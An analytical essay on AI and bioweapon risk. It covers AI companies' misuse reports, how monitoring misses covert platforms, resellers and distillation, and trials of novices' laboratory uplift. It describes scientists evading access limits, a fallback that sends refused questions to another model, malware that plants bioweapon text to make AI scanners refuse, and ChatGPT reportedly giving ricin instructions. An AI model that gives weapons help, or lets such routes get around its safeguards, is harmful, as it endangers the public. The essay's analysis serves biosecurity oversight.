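There are three possible plots, and all of them are doubtful. Counting none of them would all but settle the argument in the sceptics' favour. Counting only Gujarat puts the probability of the higher rate at 1%. Adding the Brazilian case, in which nobody has been charged, raises it to 17%. Adding the alleged poisoning in North Carolina, which few people would call a biological attack, raises it to 80%. The ratio of ten to one is also a guess. Because the result depends so heavily on how two unproven cases are classified, the argument needs much better data than anyone has published.

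Sceptics can make the point better by comparing the number of plots with the number before AI. Alexe cites an Indian defence institute's count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents worldwide since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties, because the toxin was generally crude. That is a little under one a year, so three or four would be normal in any four-year period. One or two cases in which the suspect also used a chatbot are about what we would expect if ricin plotters were no more common than before and had started using chatbots like everyone else.

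This comparison covers people already drawn to a simple toxin, and it gives good reason to doubt that chatbots have greatly increased their number. It is much less reassuring about contagious pathogens. Known attempts to make one are too rare for anyone to say how many to expect in a normal four years, and the police are least likely to catch the people most likely to succeed. If a model gave an outsider some of the skill of Bruce Ivins, who needed no accomplice, there might be no public sign of it before the attack.

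## What companies have found among their own users

AI companies have records of what people ask their models, and some of that information became public in 2026. In July the Wall Street Journal described hundreds of ChatGPT users who had asked about poisons and biological weapons. In September Anthropic published five cases of scientists using Claude for research that worried the company. Neither account includes anyone who made a weapon.

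Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives far more detail. It covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026, most of it hacking, propaganda, surveillance and fraud, and devotes about ten of its 154 pages to biology. To Anthropic's knowledge, no company had published evidence before that people might be misusing its products to develop biological weapons. Anthropic chose the most notable cases it had found, so they are not a representative sample of misuse, let alone of how biologists use Claude.

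### Anthropic's five cases

The users in these cases got around rules that bar people in certain countries from using Claude. Russia, China and North Korea are among the places Anthropic does not serve, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse*. Anthropic did not reveal where these scientists worked.

#### Chikungunya

In May 2026 Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause weeks of severe pain and has no licensed treatment, so that it would spread more easily and better evade immunity. Biologists call work that gives an organism a new or stronger property gain-of-function research. This project was also dual-use research, meaning that it could serve medicine or defence as well as weapons.

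The filters stopped every exchange connected with the request, but Anthropic investigated anyway. The application described civilian researchers but placed the work at a military research institute. Chikungunya also circulates naturally, so a deliberate release would be hard to tell from an ordinary outbreak.

Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models. Many of the scientists were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. The developer had built a fallback that used a competitor's model for questions Claude would refuse. Anthropic closed the accounts and worked with partners to take down the network, but the operator was back within days. Anthropic also shared its findings with governments and the other AI companies affected.

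Claude later helped edit written work from the same project, from which Anthropic inferred that the research had gone beyond a funding proposal. The new documents described the changes to the virus as a loss of function rather than a gain. That wording could be meant to disguise the work, or it could be accurate.

#### Bird flu

Also in May, Anthropic found a researcher who had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about highly pathogenic bird flu. These viruses kill about half of the people with confirmed infections, but they do not yet spread efficiently from person to person. The researcher was planning experiments on how the viruses adapt to mammals, spread through the air, and cause severe disease beyond the lungs and airways. This work could help health agencies recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it could also produce a dangerous one that someone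 might release on purpose or by accident.

All the answers came from Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had released under its lighter protections. Its stronger models have filters that block this kind of work. Claude helped plan the experiments, analyse data and write up the research. Anthropic judged this help to be limited and mainly clerical, and thought a more capable model would have helped much more. The case is Anthropic's best evidence that its safeguards make a difference. But it also means that models Anthropic had cleared for lighter protection helped with research the company considers among the most dangerous.

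Anthropic is less consistent about how far the work had got. It describes a research plan in its very early phases, then cites the case as evidence of active laboratory programmes that are developing the skills and materials to create pandemic pathogens. The stronger claim seems to be based on labels in the researcher's data, which suggested that the group had samples of the virus, though it could have had them without altering them.

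#### Smallpox's relatives

Claude Opus 5, a much more capable model, drafted an entire grant application in about an hour for someone studying orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox. The applicant's laboratory had links to a state and said it had access to high-containment facilities. Claude supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan.

The filters did not intervene, because the applicant proposed to weaken a virus by removing a gene that helps it evade the immune system. Anthropic notes that the same knowledge would help someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen that ability. Anthropic was also suspicious of the account, which belonged to a reseller. More than a dozen unrelated customers had used it to exchange tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

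An hour is very fast for a grant application, but Anthropic does not estimate how long the scientists would have taken without Claude or say whether the result was good enough to win funding.

#### Venoms and toxins

The last two cases involved substances that cannot spread between people. One researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of toxins from venomous animals, and then a system for generating improved versions of them. The stated aim was to find painkillers, antidepressants and other drugs, but the catalogue also included compounds that could cause paralysis.

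Anthropic was suspicious because some of these compounds derive from toxins under export controls and the work was part of a state-supported programme. International assessments had also raised concerns about this class of toxin and the use of AI for biological weapons in the same location. Anthropic adds that the researchers cited articles on the dual-use nature of protein design, but a conscientious scientist would cite them too.

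The other researcher used a computer to redesign a range of toxins for a national research programme, again with mostly medical aims. The work included part of a bacterial toxin and a protein from a virus that causes haemorrhagic fever. The researcher used Claude to help write quarterly progress reports and told it to keep the descriptions of these two substances vague.

Nearly all the work in both cases got past the filters. Anthropic had designed them to keep novices from making known weapons, not to stop experts from studying new compounds. It closed the accounts in May 2026 for breaking its location rules, so it did not have to decide whether the research was dangerous.

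### What the cases establish

Anthropic describes the people involved as working scientists and does not assert that any of them intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries because publicity could put them in danger. It also left out the exact agents and techniques. In its view, the cases show that institutions linked to states of concern are doing significant dual-use research and routinely evade Anthropic's controls to use Claude, but do not show that a biological threat is imminent.

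The five cases are meant to provide evidence that people would use a model to develop biological weapons in the real world. Anthropic writes that evaluations provide evidence of a model's ability but "cannot concretely demonstrate" that anyone would use it this way. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* mistakenly applies these words to the five cases, although the cases cannot demonstrate it either.

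These cases do provide good evidence that scientists in these institutions will go to some trouble to get American models. They also show that Claude gave some real help, which Anthropic says ranged from organising documents to speeding up research. How much difference this made is unknown. In its chapter on hacking, Anthropic defines uplift as the additional harm that people cause with AI, and assesses it by speed, scale and depth. In biology it estimates uplift only for the bird flu case, and that estimate is a judgement made without a comparison group.

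These users were trained scientists with laboratories, unlike the beginners in most uplift trials. The sceptics' argument about tacit knowledge is less reassuring here, because these users may already have the practical skill that novices lack. That skill also means they could probably have done much of the work without Claude. The cases are therefore mostly relevant to the danger behind Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, in which an expert team uses AI to make something new.

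Anthropic also looked at 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable dual-use potential. McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reported for CNN that all of them involved potentially concerning activity, which is not what Anthropic wrote. The count does not show how common such research is among Claude's users in general, because Anthropic searched only activity it had linked to these institutions.

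#### Reactions

Others drew stronger conclusions than Anthropic did. Andrew Weber, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Pentagon under President Obama, read the report before its release. In the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, he told Volz that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Weber may know more about these institutions than Anthropic published, but the article quotes no further evidence from him. He wants companies to limit access to models with this level of biological ability to trusted researchers.

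Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly directed the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, also saw the report early. She considered it real-world evidence that bad actors were secretly trying to use advanced AI to build pathogens. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon, but found it concerning that a military institution was doing it.

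Volz quotes no scientist who disputed Anthropic's reading. An outside virologist would struggle to dispute it, because Anthropic withheld the details that might show whether an experiment was routine. The scientists whose accounts Anthropic closed could not defend themselves publicly without identifying themselves.

Some coverage left out the uncertainty. Prothom Alo opened its report by claiming that Anthropic had disrupted attempts to use Claude to develop biological weapons. Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell* was closer to the source, describing experiments that "could feed into" weapons development and noting that Anthropic cannot be certain what the research was ultimately for.

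### How to judge intent

Anthropic argues that the most dangerous users are unlikely to reveal their intentions. Someone who openly asks for help making a weapon is probably not very sophisticated, whereas a capable weapons programme can present its work as medical and give a plausible reason for every question.

The scientists may not know the purpose of their own work. Anthropic's example is Biopreparat, the Soviet organisation that secretly developed biological weapons. Most of its thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Ken Alibek, who became its first deputy director before defecting in 1992, described colleagues who learned the truth only after a promotion. A researcher could therefore sincerely tell Claude that a project was peaceful and be wrong.

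This warning is reasonable, but taken too far it would make every biologist a suspect. If a weapons programme can look exactly like medical research, the resemblance proves nothing either way. Investigators have to rely on signs that are more common in weapons programmes than in honest research.

Several of Anthropic's signs are weak by this standard. Hiding one's location is weak evidence of intent, because any scientist, including one who studies cancer, has to do it to use Claude from a country without access. Most of the roughly 35 research efforts in the 30-day review were ordinary science. Sending refused questions to another model is more suspicious, but honest scientists may also do it when a filter blocks them by mistake, as Fable's often did. Researchers may be vague in a progress report to protect unpublished results or a possible patent. A military laboratory is a stronger sign,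 though armies also study mosquito-borne diseases to protect their soldiers.

An example with invented numbers shows how much an investigator can learn from one sign. Suppose that one in 100 state-backed projects on dangerous pathogens serves a weapons programme, and that half of the weapons projects describe their materials vaguely, compared with a tenth of the honest ones. Out of 10,000 projects, 50 weapons projects and 990 honest ones would be vague. About 5% of the vague projects would therefore serve a weapons programme, five times the original rate, but the rest would be innocent. Several independent signs could raise the chance much further. The signs in these cases are not clearly independent, because a state-run laboratory in a country without access to Claude will tend to show several of them whatever it is working on.

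A 5% chance may be enough to justify closing an account. The scientist loses a commercial product that the company never offered in that country, while the company avoids a small chance of contributing to a catastrophe. Anthropic gave the New York Times much the same reason for erring on the side of caution. But calling someone a weapons developer, as Weber did, requires far stronger evidence than refusing them service.

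### The accounts OpenAI closed

The Journal published its investigation of ChatGPT users on 25 July 2026, according to CybersecAsia. It reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons since the previous summer. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) notes that OpenAI told the Journal most of the questions concerned poisons. Some users asked how to spread pathogens through the air or make measles resist the vaccine, and Herald Business reports that the chatbot answered.

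The experts who judged some of these answers lethally accurate assessed only the text, so they could not tell whether the users could have followed the instructions or how much those users could have found without ChatGPT. The Quebec case shows that a chatbot was not essential, at least for ricin. Pearl thinks reliable books are probably still more dangerous than AI models, though he worries about where the technology is heading.

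*ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș*, a Romanian account of the investigation, describes one of these users, who received detailed instructions for making ricin and then reportedly referred to killing his parents. He revealed far more about his intentions than any of the scientists in Anthropic's cases did.

OpenAI closed these accounts without telling the police. It told the Journal that it reports conversations when it finds an "imminent and credible risk" of harm, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*. This implies that OpenAI decided these users did not pose such a risk, which looks questionable given the remark about killing parents. Suspending an account may also do little to stop a determined person. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned the suspect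 in the Tumbler Ridge school shooting about eight months before the attack.

Reporting every flagged user would create a different problem, because almost all of them could be innocent. Suppose ten million people ask a chatbot about pathogens or poisons in a year, and ten of them are planning an attack. If a filter flags 90% of the planners and one in 10,000 of everyone else, it will flag nine planners and about 1,000 other people. Fewer than 1% of the flagged users would be planners, even though the filter is far more accurate than most. Someone would still have to read the conversations to identify the planners.

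OpenAI replied that it trains its models to refuse requests that could help someone harm people, tests them before release, and has made its safeguards "significantly stronger". This may well be true, but it is hard to check because the published accounts differ on when the conversations took place. The Romanian account dates the conversations behind the investigation to early 2026, while others place at least some of them in the summer of 2025. If ChatGPT was still giving such answers in 2026, they got past the strict safeguards OpenAI had adopted the previous summer.

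The Journal's sources also described disagreements inside the company. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating in the autumn of 2025, although employees kept finding troubling answers after its release. OpenAI had publicly treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as "High" in biology, and it still applied that threshold to GPT-5.5, so the lower rating may have been internal. Executives reportedly also told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because refusals would obstruct health researchers. Anthropic made a similar trade-off when it relaxed Fable's filters.

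IBTimes UK reports that people asked Claude, Gemini and Grok similar questions. According to the Romanian account, the Journal could not tell whether these conversations were real attempts to obtain weapons information or tests of the chatbots' limits. None of Anthropic's five cases involves a member of the public asking for a poison recipe, but companies choose what goes into their misuse reports. Someone who read only Anthropic's report might think that suspicious users of AI in biology are mostly state-funded virologists, while someone who read only the Journal might think they are mostly amateurs interested in poison.

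### A doubtful case at Google

Google seems to have found a much more blatant request. In September 2026, the broadcaster Capital FM reported that, according to Google, a person had tried to get Gemini to provide a "complete, step-by-step technical guide" to making biological weapons. Capital FM was covering Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a report mainly about hacking that was published on 8 September.

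Other accounts of Google's findings suggest a different explanation. Ynet's *גוגל* and CTech's *Cybercriminals are turning AI's safety guardrails against it* both describe a criminal group that planted text about biological and nuclear weapons inside its malware. The group expected security programs that use language models to refuse to process a file containing such text, and so miss the harmful code. SecurityBrief US also describes planted text meant to make AI scanners fail or skip their analysis.

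The guide that Capital FM mentions sounds very much like this planted text. If so, the criminals wrote the request for a security scanner to read and did not want an answer. Neither Ynet nor CTech mentions anyone asking Gemini for a weapons guide. Google could have found both a decoy and a real request, but the resemblance is close enough that Capital FM's account is poor evidence that a Gemini user wanted a biological weapon.

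The trick can also inflate a company's statistics on biological misuse. If its filters react to the words "biological weapon", those statistics will include some attempts to get ordinary malware past a scanner.

### What monitoring misses

A company can examine only the conversations that pass through its own systems, and it does not keep all of those. Some business customers use services that store no record of what their users ask. Hospitals and law firms, for example, have good reasons to want this. The platform in the chikungunya case used such a service to hide its customers' conversations.

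A company may not know who is behind a conversation, even when it has the transcript. The orthopoxvirus application came through an account that more than a dozen customers were using. Some customers also do not know which model they are using. Anthropic accuses Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, of secretly passing almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days. Moonshot declined to comment to CNN. If one of those customers had asked about a pathogen, Anthropic would have seen a question from a fraudulent account, and the customer would have thought Kimi was answering.

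Banning users can make their misuse harder to detect, so a fall in detected misuse doesn't necessarily mean that fewer people are trying. After Anthropic's bans, the chikungunya platform's developer changed the service to send sensitive biology questions to more permissive models instead of Claude. Anthropic learned of this only because Claude had written much of the code. Otherwise, it would have seen just a drop in worrying questions and might have concluded that its safeguards had deterred the researchers.

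Downloaded models are even harder to monitor, because people can run them privately and remove their safeguards. Pearl suggests that today's most alarming abilities could be available in an uncensored model in perhaps two years, though he notes that defences against such tampering are also improving. Hackers already use downloaded models to avoid the monitoring built into commercial services. Ynet reports that Google found an espionage group installing them on its victims' own cloud systems. A group working on a pathogen could do the same.

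These private models may also acquire abilities from companies' most carefully guarded models through distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic says that operators affiliated with Alibaba collected more than 151 million exchanges with Claude for distillation between May and July 2026. In Anthropic's experiments, distillation could pass on dangerous biological abilities even when few of the exchanges were about biology, and it did not pass on Claude's safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models, so outside confirmation would be valuable. If the finding holds, a filter that blocks all dangerous biology questions will not prevent a copy from learning to answer them.

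Users who disguise their purpose can evade monitoring even when the company has every message and knows who sent it. The venom catalogue was useful for finding both painkillers and poisons, and more data would not have changed that. Anthropic concludes that filters cannot prevent the harm from such work without also blocking its benefits, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is to vet users. Vetting would probably have excluded the scientists in Anthropic's five cases, who came from institutions it would not have approved. But it might well have admitted Bruce Ivins, who had a respected government employer and a legitimate reason to ask almost anything about anthrax.

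## Whether good test answers turn into success in a laboratory

Most tests of AI models end with a written answer, but an attacker has to make something physical. A beginner may fail to get the right answer from a model that could give it, and someone who has the right answer may still be unable to carry it out. Researchers have run trials with questions, written plans and real laboratory work. Several of these trials used models from mid-2025, so comparing them shows roughly at which stage the models are no longer useful.

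### Plans on paper

The question first came up in 2023 with a classroom exercise at MIT. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that chatbots took less than an hour to name possible pandemic pathogens and suggest how someone might get hold of them. The exercise did not measure how much further the students got than they would have with a search engine.

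In a study published in 2024, OpenAI tested 100 people on questions about creating a biological threat. Some had GPT-4, and others had only the internet. GPT-4 improved accuracy slightly at most, and the difference was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it. In another study published that year, the research organisation RAND had people play attackers and plan an operation with or without a language model, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were.

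Both results, which sceptics still cite, are about models that companies have long since replaced. Anthropic notes that the RAND experiment took place in 2023 and that models were substantially better by mid-2025. GPT-4 dates from March 2023. Any benefit from AI was too small for either study to detect, which does not show that AI was useless.

Anthropic's own planning trials had a similar design but a different result. In the trial that Deloitte graded, people using Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.7 times as high as people with only the internet, and people using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.5 times as high. Anthropic's range for the Opus 4 group implies a ratio between 2 and 3, but the range would be wider if it allowed for error in the small internet-only group. Anthropic also reports that plans written with the Claude 4 models had substantially fewer critical failures, but it calls text-based trials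 "imperfect proxies" for real situations.

The change between 2023 and 2025 is probably real, because the study designs were similar and the models were much better. However, Anthropic's groups had only eight to ten people each.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test, which dates from April 2025, includes questions about failed experiments. Virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except a language model or a colleague.

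A specialist's score of 22% is better than it sounds, because the marking is strict. Each question lists several statements, and a correct answer has to pick out all the true ones and none of the false ones. Someone guessing at random would get a list of four statements right one time in 16, and a list of ten right about one time in 1,000.

When the test came out, the leading model scored 43.8%, about twice the virologists' average, and outscored 94% of them. Anthropic says Claude went from below the experts to comfortably above them within a year.

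These scores measure what a model can answer when the question is well written. Specialists wrote the questions and included the details that mattered. A beginner with a failed experiment would have to notice those details and know to include them.

### What beginners get out of a model

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether beginners could use this knowledge. The study gave 57 people tasks from eight sets of biology problems, all of which could be done at a computer. Ten participants, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one long task, either with AI or without it. The hardest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Participants with AI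 could switch between several leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners with no scientific training scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, slightly higher than the virologists. On a test about human pathogens, AI raised their score from 10.4% to 41.3%.

Zhang and colleagues found that beginners' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17% with AI, or roughly three and a half times. They report that beginners with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, and Chan and colleagues repeat this, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so even the lowest plausible value is a large effect.

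On most of the tests, though, the best model working alone did better than beginners who had models to help them. In a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2% and beginners with AI scored 25.3%. The beginners did not always accept the models' correct answers, and those who deferred to the models more tended to score higher. Deferring works well in a written test, where a beginner can copy the model's answer without understanding it, but in a laboratory the beginner still has to carry out the experiment.

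AI made no difference in one long virology task, where people without it scored 58.2% and people with it scored 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the scientific paper the task was based on, and they suspect this removed most of AI's advantage. If so, models help beginners partly by finding the right source. The result is weak evidence of this, because the researchers also left out part of the instructions by mistake.

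Participants were also overconfident. When they said they were 100% sure of an answer, those with AI were right about 45% of the time and those without it about 35%. In a laboratory, a confident mistake can waste days of work before anyone discovers it.

These participants may have been better at using AI than a typical beginner, since some had experience evaluating language models. Everyone knew which group they were in, which could have affected how hard they tried. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a more than fivefold difference on the virology test.

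### The largest laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison in a laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people each attended up to 39 four-hour sessions at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates and half were studying a biological subject, so they were not representative of the public.

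Of the 153 participants, 77 chosen at random could use both AI and the internet, while the other 76 could use only the internet. The AI group had access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Before the random assignment, everyone had four hours of training in using language models so that the groups would start equal.

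The tasks were harmless but resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants started with a pipetting exercise. The core sequence was to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a virus that does not cause disease. A fifth task was to measure an amount of RNA.

Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to choose which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which participants had used AI. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance, which kept them from choosing a more striking one later.

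That measure was the share of people who completed the whole core sequence. Four of the 77 with AI did so, compared with five of the 76 without it. The table gives the share who succeeded at each task. Some percentages are calculated from the differences and ratios the researchers published.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 |
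| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 |
| Whole core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The closest is for growing cells, where a gap that large in AI's favour would appear about 6% of the time if AI made no difference. Among the 128 people who attended almost every session, the gap was wider (80% against 63%) and statistically significant. But the researchers tested four tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect on any of them and the tasks were independent, the chance of at least one result that strong would still be about 10%. The AI group also finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner on average, so some benefit is likely.

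#### The estimate of 1.4

Because so few people completed the core sequence, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The model gives about an 85% chance that AI helps at all. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the registered measure, though it uses far more of the data.

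If AI made people 1.42 times as likely to succeed at each of three independent tasks, the gains would multiply, and people would be about 2.9 times as likely to complete all three. The trial shows no sign of this. For the core sequence, the same model gives a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. One likely reason is that the tasks were not independent, because an able and patient person tends to do well at all of them. Another is that AI did not help people finish assembling DNA, which the sequence required.

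The AI group did get further through the work. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. Still, it suggests that AI helped people get started, which could matter more in a project with no eight-week limit.

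### What the trial could have missed

Hong and colleagues chose the trial's size by assuming that 18.8% of people without AI and 40.4% of people with it would complete the core sequence. At those rates, 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect the difference 90% of the time. The tasks turned out to be much harder, and a trial in which almost everyone fails is unlikely to detect anything but a very large effect.

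Suppose that AI really doubled the chance of completing the sequence, from 6.6% to 13.2%. The difference between two groups of this size would vary from one trial to the next with a standard error of

√(0.066 × 0.934 / 76 + 0.132 × 0.868 / 77) ≈ 0.048, or 4.8 percentage points.

The true difference, 6.6 points, is 1.38 standard errors. The trial used a one-sided test, which checks only for a benefit from AI and requires a difference of about 1.64 standard errors. By this approximation, it would detect a real doubling about 39% of the time. The more common two-sided test requires 1.96 standard errors and would detect it only about 28% of the time. The researchers calculated a similar chance of detection, 36%, if AI doubled the odds of success, and 73% if it tripled them. To detect a true doubling 80% of the time, a one-sided trial would need about 250 people in each group.

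The completion rate, which was the registered measure, was slightly lower with AI. This counts against AI having doubled the rate but doesn't rule that out. Nine people finished the sequence, and four of them had AI. The chance of exactly that split is about 24% if AI made no difference and about 10% if AI doubled the chance of success. Someone who began by thinking these two possibilities equally likely should now give the doubling a probability of about 29%. The 95% interval for the ratio of the completion rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the rate to about a quarter or raised it more than two and a half times.

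The trial's conditions could have made participants either more or less successful than a real group would be. Participants did not have to find a laboratory, buy materials, hide their work or join the tasks into one continuous project, so a group of beginners working in secret would probably do worse. But a real group could take longer than eight weeks, study at home and ask other people for advice, all of which the trial's rules prohibited.

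### Where the beginners got stuck

More than half of the people with only the internet managed to grow cells, a task that depends heavily on tacit knowledge. Hong and colleagues had expected far fewer to succeed, and say the result challenges the assumption that the need for tacit knowledge would make the task difficult for beginners.

Assembling DNA went much worse. Part of the difficulty was identifying the right DNA fragments and materials from the sequences participants were given. The models often produced incorrect sequences or suggested the wrong materials. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but they asked for the correct ones at about the same rate.

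How people used the models also limited the benefit. They sent an average of 23 messages a day, but 40% never uploaded a picture. A photograph of a dish or an instrument might have helped. Those who used AI most were not significantly better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which makes sense for skills that are easier to show than to describe. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

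Two much smaller trials had the opposite problem, because most people could do their tasks without AI. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people followed basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well. A model can't improve much on the internet group's results if that group already succeeds at nearly everything.

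Romero-Severson and colleagues had ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none with laboratory experience in biology, try to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1, and five had only the internet. The work took three days, and everyone had two attempts. Three of the five people with o1 finished on their first attempt, against one of the five without it. If o1 made no difference, a split at least that favourable to it would occur about a quarter of the time. After the second attempt, four people with o1 and three without it had finished, and a chemical test confirmed the product for three people with o1 and two without it.

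Specialists also helped anyone who got stuck, so the study cannot show what either group would have achieved alone. Its more useful findings come from watching people work. An earlier version of the experiment used a form of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had no red button. With o1 this mostly stopped, but users complained that reading its long answers slowed the experiment down. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such trials will rarely be large enough for a statistical test, so they should concentrate on how AI changes what people do.

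### How the benefit shrinks

The next table compares trials with models from mid-2025. The comparison is only rough because the participants and scoring differed between trials.

| Task | Trial | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions | Zhang and colleagues | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Plan to acquire a weapon, with Opus 4 | Anthropic | 25% | 63% | 2.5 |
| Growing cells | Hong and colleagues | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.2 |
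| Core laboratory sequence | Hong and colleagues | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The ratio falls as the work becomes more physical, partly because of arithmetic. For growing cells, 55% of people succeeded without help, so even perfect help could only have made success 1.8 times as likely, and the ratio could never have matched the one for virology questions. The gain in growing cells was 13.6 percentage points, which is more than the ten-point minimum that the Amazon researchers use for material uplift, although their rule has other conditions too. The 1.8 limit did not apply to the core sequence, and AI produced no visible gain in it.

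This is good evidence that a model's high score on a written test does not fully translate into laboratory success for beginners who use it. But nobody can use a new model's score on the Virology Capabilities Test to work out how many more beginners would succeed, because researchers have measured the laboratory effect for only a few models, and imprecisely.

Some experts think the laboratory trial understates the danger. According to a later analysis that Chan and colleagues describe, people overstate the barrier of tacit knowledge, and current models can accurately guide a user through recreating a live virus from synthetic DNA. If that is right, it would solve the problem of wrong information. But people in the trial also had trouble finding accurate written guidance, recognising it and following it.

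### Newer models and trained people

The models in all these trials are now at least a year old, and newer ones may avoid some of the mistakes that held beginners back. Tests without human users give some idea of how much the newer models have improved.

*ABC-Bench* (2026) covers tasks that combine biology with programming, such as designing DNA fragments and writing instructions for laboratory robots. Leading models match or beat human experts on it. In an accompanying laboratory experiment, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a program that directed a robot to assemble DNA correctly. Beginners in the AI group of the large trial could also use o4-mini, but only 16% of them assembled their DNA. The assembly tasks differed, but the contrast suggests that a model can achieve more by controlling a machine than by advising a beginner.

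Robots could therefore weaken the case for reassurance, because they follow instructions exactly and do not depend on a person's manual skill. Chan and colleagues describe a system of AI models and a two-armed robot that grew cells about as well as people do by hand. But someone still has to own or hire the robot, load it with the right materials and notice when it fails, so for now this is more relevant to a well-funded organisation than to a lone beginner.

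*TwinLab-Bench* (2026), published in November, reports weaker results for the models. It tests whether AI systems can design their own experiments in computer simulations of real laboratories, using mostly real data. The strongest model averages below 50 out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5 loses marks even on decisions it has set out in full before the experiment begins. Its most common experimental error is to accept an explanation without running a test that could rule out the alternatives. A beginner who relied on such a model could spend weeks pursuing the wrong cause of a failure. However, the test measures whether a model can do the work of an independent scientist, and someone copying a known procedure needs much less help from it.

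Trained scientists may benefit from AI in ways that a trial with beginners cannot detect. Hong and colleagues note that experts can spot bad suggestions and ask more precise questions, and think this may explain why AI has helped researchers in other studies. Chan and colleagues cite an example in which junior researchers used the AI system CRISPR-GPT to plan gene-editing experiments, then carried them out successfully. This shows that the advice was good enough to use, but not how well the same researchers would have done without it.

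Chan and colleagues expect people with some university biology to gain more from AI than complete novices, and specialists to gain mainly speed and breadth. They warn against using one group's results to predict another's. The trial of 153 beginners is therefore relevant to Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, which concerns people with a basic technical background. It provides almost no evidence about CB-2, or about experienced virologists like those in Anthropic's misuse report.

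### Why both sides cite the same trial

Sceptics can point out that the trial was large for its kind, that its staff did not know who had AI, and that the researchers had chosen the main measure in advance. On that measure, people with AI did no better than people without it, and far fewer of them finished than forecasters had expected. The models had been beating virologists on written questions for months, so anyone who had used those scores to predict the trial's result would have been badly wrong.

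People who are more worried reply that the trial could easily have missed a doubling, and that most of its secondary results favour AI. They also stress the age of the models. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out before the eight weeks were over, and companies have released many more models since. Hong and colleagues themselves say that the results may not be suitable for estimating the worst that leading models could do.

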